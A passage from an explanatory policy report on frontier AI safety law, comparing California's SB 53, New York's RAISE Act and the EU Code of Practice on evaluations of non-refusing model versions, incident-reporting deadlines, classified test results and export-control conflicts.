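| California's Attorney General | SB 53 | As high as the framework's | The developer, by amending its framework | Up to $1 million per violation | The courts or Congress |
| New York's new office, from 2027 | RAISE Act | Unknown until it makes rules | The office | Similar to California's | The courts, the legislature or Congress |
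| Courts | Legal power over the parties | Low before a ruling, higher after | Higher courts or legislatures | Orders, penalties and damages | Appeal courts |

### How advice gains legal force

The Forum and the auditors cannot impose sanctions, but their advice can bind a developer if a law refers to it. How strongly it binds depends on how the law refers to it.

SB 53 gives outside advice little weight, because it only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" standards and industry best practice. But if the invented developer had written in its framework that it follows the Forum's advice on refusals, counting refusals as failures would have broken the framework and therefore the law. It would probably have complied if it had written that it "considers" such advice.

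SB 53 has a much stronger mechanism for incident reporting. If California accepts a federal document in place of its own reporting rules, a developer that chooses to follow the document and then fails to comply violates state law. California could therefore enforce federal guidance that the federal government could not. SB 53 has no such mechanism for testing. If it did, the state could adopt CAISI's guide to uplift studies, for example, without designing any studies itself.

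The EU Code's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations is stronger, because following common practice isn't enough to meet it. If a private evaluator invents a better method, that can therefore raise what the Code requires, even though the evaluator has no authority over anyone.

When signatories to the Code list the risks their models could pose, they must consider relevant information from initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for the purpose. The Code gives the international network of government institutes as an example. AISI can't order a developer to look into a new danger, but if the AI Office endorsed the network, a warning from it would be hard to leave out. Signatories must also report how far their security measures match international standards or other relevant guidance, such as the think tank RAND's report on securing model weights.

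Courts can use custom as evidence of reasonable care, but *The T.J. Hooper* shows that it isn't decisive. In a negligence case about the invented developer, the Forum's report would help show that the company could have known of a better way to treat refusals.

All three routes give some legal influence to whoever writes the advice. The Forum's members are the companies that the laws regulate, so they can help set the standard by which a regulator or judge later assesses them. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law that would let agencies start a formal standard-setting process, draw on best practices from industry commitments and hold companies to the result. Companies would still supply much of the material, but an agency would choose what to adopt.

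### Tracing one practice: testing a model that doesn't refuse

The practice of testing a version of a model that rarely refuses appears in company policy, the EU's Code and a template for new frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for such a version in April 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's report of the same month advised testers to separate refusals from inability. In July, Samwald and colleagues wrote into the Code that test teams should get, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists".

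In August 2025, METR (2025) published a template for safety frameworks with sections on qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources, which the Code treats together. METR had based an older version on the Code's third draft. The template is in the public domain, so any developer can copy it. If a developer copied a promise to test a non-refusing version of its model into the framework it publishes in California, SB 53 would make that promise binding.

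The template is evidence of influence, but there is no public evidence that a developer adopted its wording. OpenAI later gave SecureBio a non-refusing version of Astra, but OpenAI's own policy had called for such a version before the final Code existed, so it might have done this anyway. The dates don't show that OpenAI influenced the Code either, because the Commission published the third draft in March 2025, a month before OpenAI's framework. Both may have taken the idea from testers who were already using it.

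The AI Office in Brussels may have better evidence. Signatories must record how and why they update their frameworks and give the Office unredacted access to each update within five working days. A record that a framework was "changed to meet the Code" would settle the matter, but the public has no right to see it.

The influence of company practice on law is easier to prove for the frameworks themselves, because California lawmakers acknowledged it. In SB 53, the Legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* also concluded that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do.

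### When the strictest reading is not enough

Most disagreements between the interpreters are about strictness, and a developer can satisfy both sides by doing more. The invented developer could test for every danger on either the European or the American list, allow 20 working days, bring in an expert evaluator for each danger and rerun the tasks the model refused on a version that doesn't refuse. That would remove its clear failures under the Code and AAL-1, and California would still pass it. But the developer couldn't know how the NSA, the government institutes or a court would judge its testing.

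No single law is the strictest on everything, so a developer can't comply everywhere by following one jurisdiction's rules. New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The EU's Code allows two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. If an incident fell under both the New York and EU rules, the EU's deadline would come first for a power cut and New York's for a stolen model.

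The Code says evaluators should have a version of the model without safeguards, while California's complaint criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards. A developer can satisfy both by containing the model more securely, and the Code requires sandboxes and extra security for evaluators with deeper access. This costs money and may take time, because the Code's security rules also call for background checks on contractors who might get access to an unreleased model's weights.

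Classified test results can bring EU and American law into conflict. Suppose the developer had sent its model to the NSA and received a classified result showing that the model was extremely good at hacking. The EU's Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, but disclosing this one could break American law. California avoids the problem by allowing redactions for national security or to comply with federal law. The Code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its methods, so the developer could run an unclassified substitute and report that score. This is only a partial solution, because if the substitute missed what the NSA had found, the AI Office would get a reassuring score that the developer knew to be misleading.

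Export controls could cause a worse conflict. If the Commerce Department restricted the invented model, as it did two Anthropic models in June, while the AI Office was demanding access to the weights, the developer would have to defy one of them. Following the strictest reading of both sets of rules wouldn't help, because the developer would have to share nothing abroad and also give European evaluators everything they need. The developer could withdraw the model from the EU, but the Commission might still want to investigate the period when it was on sale. An American company would probably obey Washington and risk the European fine, since it can leave the European market more easily than its own country. Only the US and the EU could remove the conflict, for example by agreeing that European evaluators may examine the model on a secure site in the United States.
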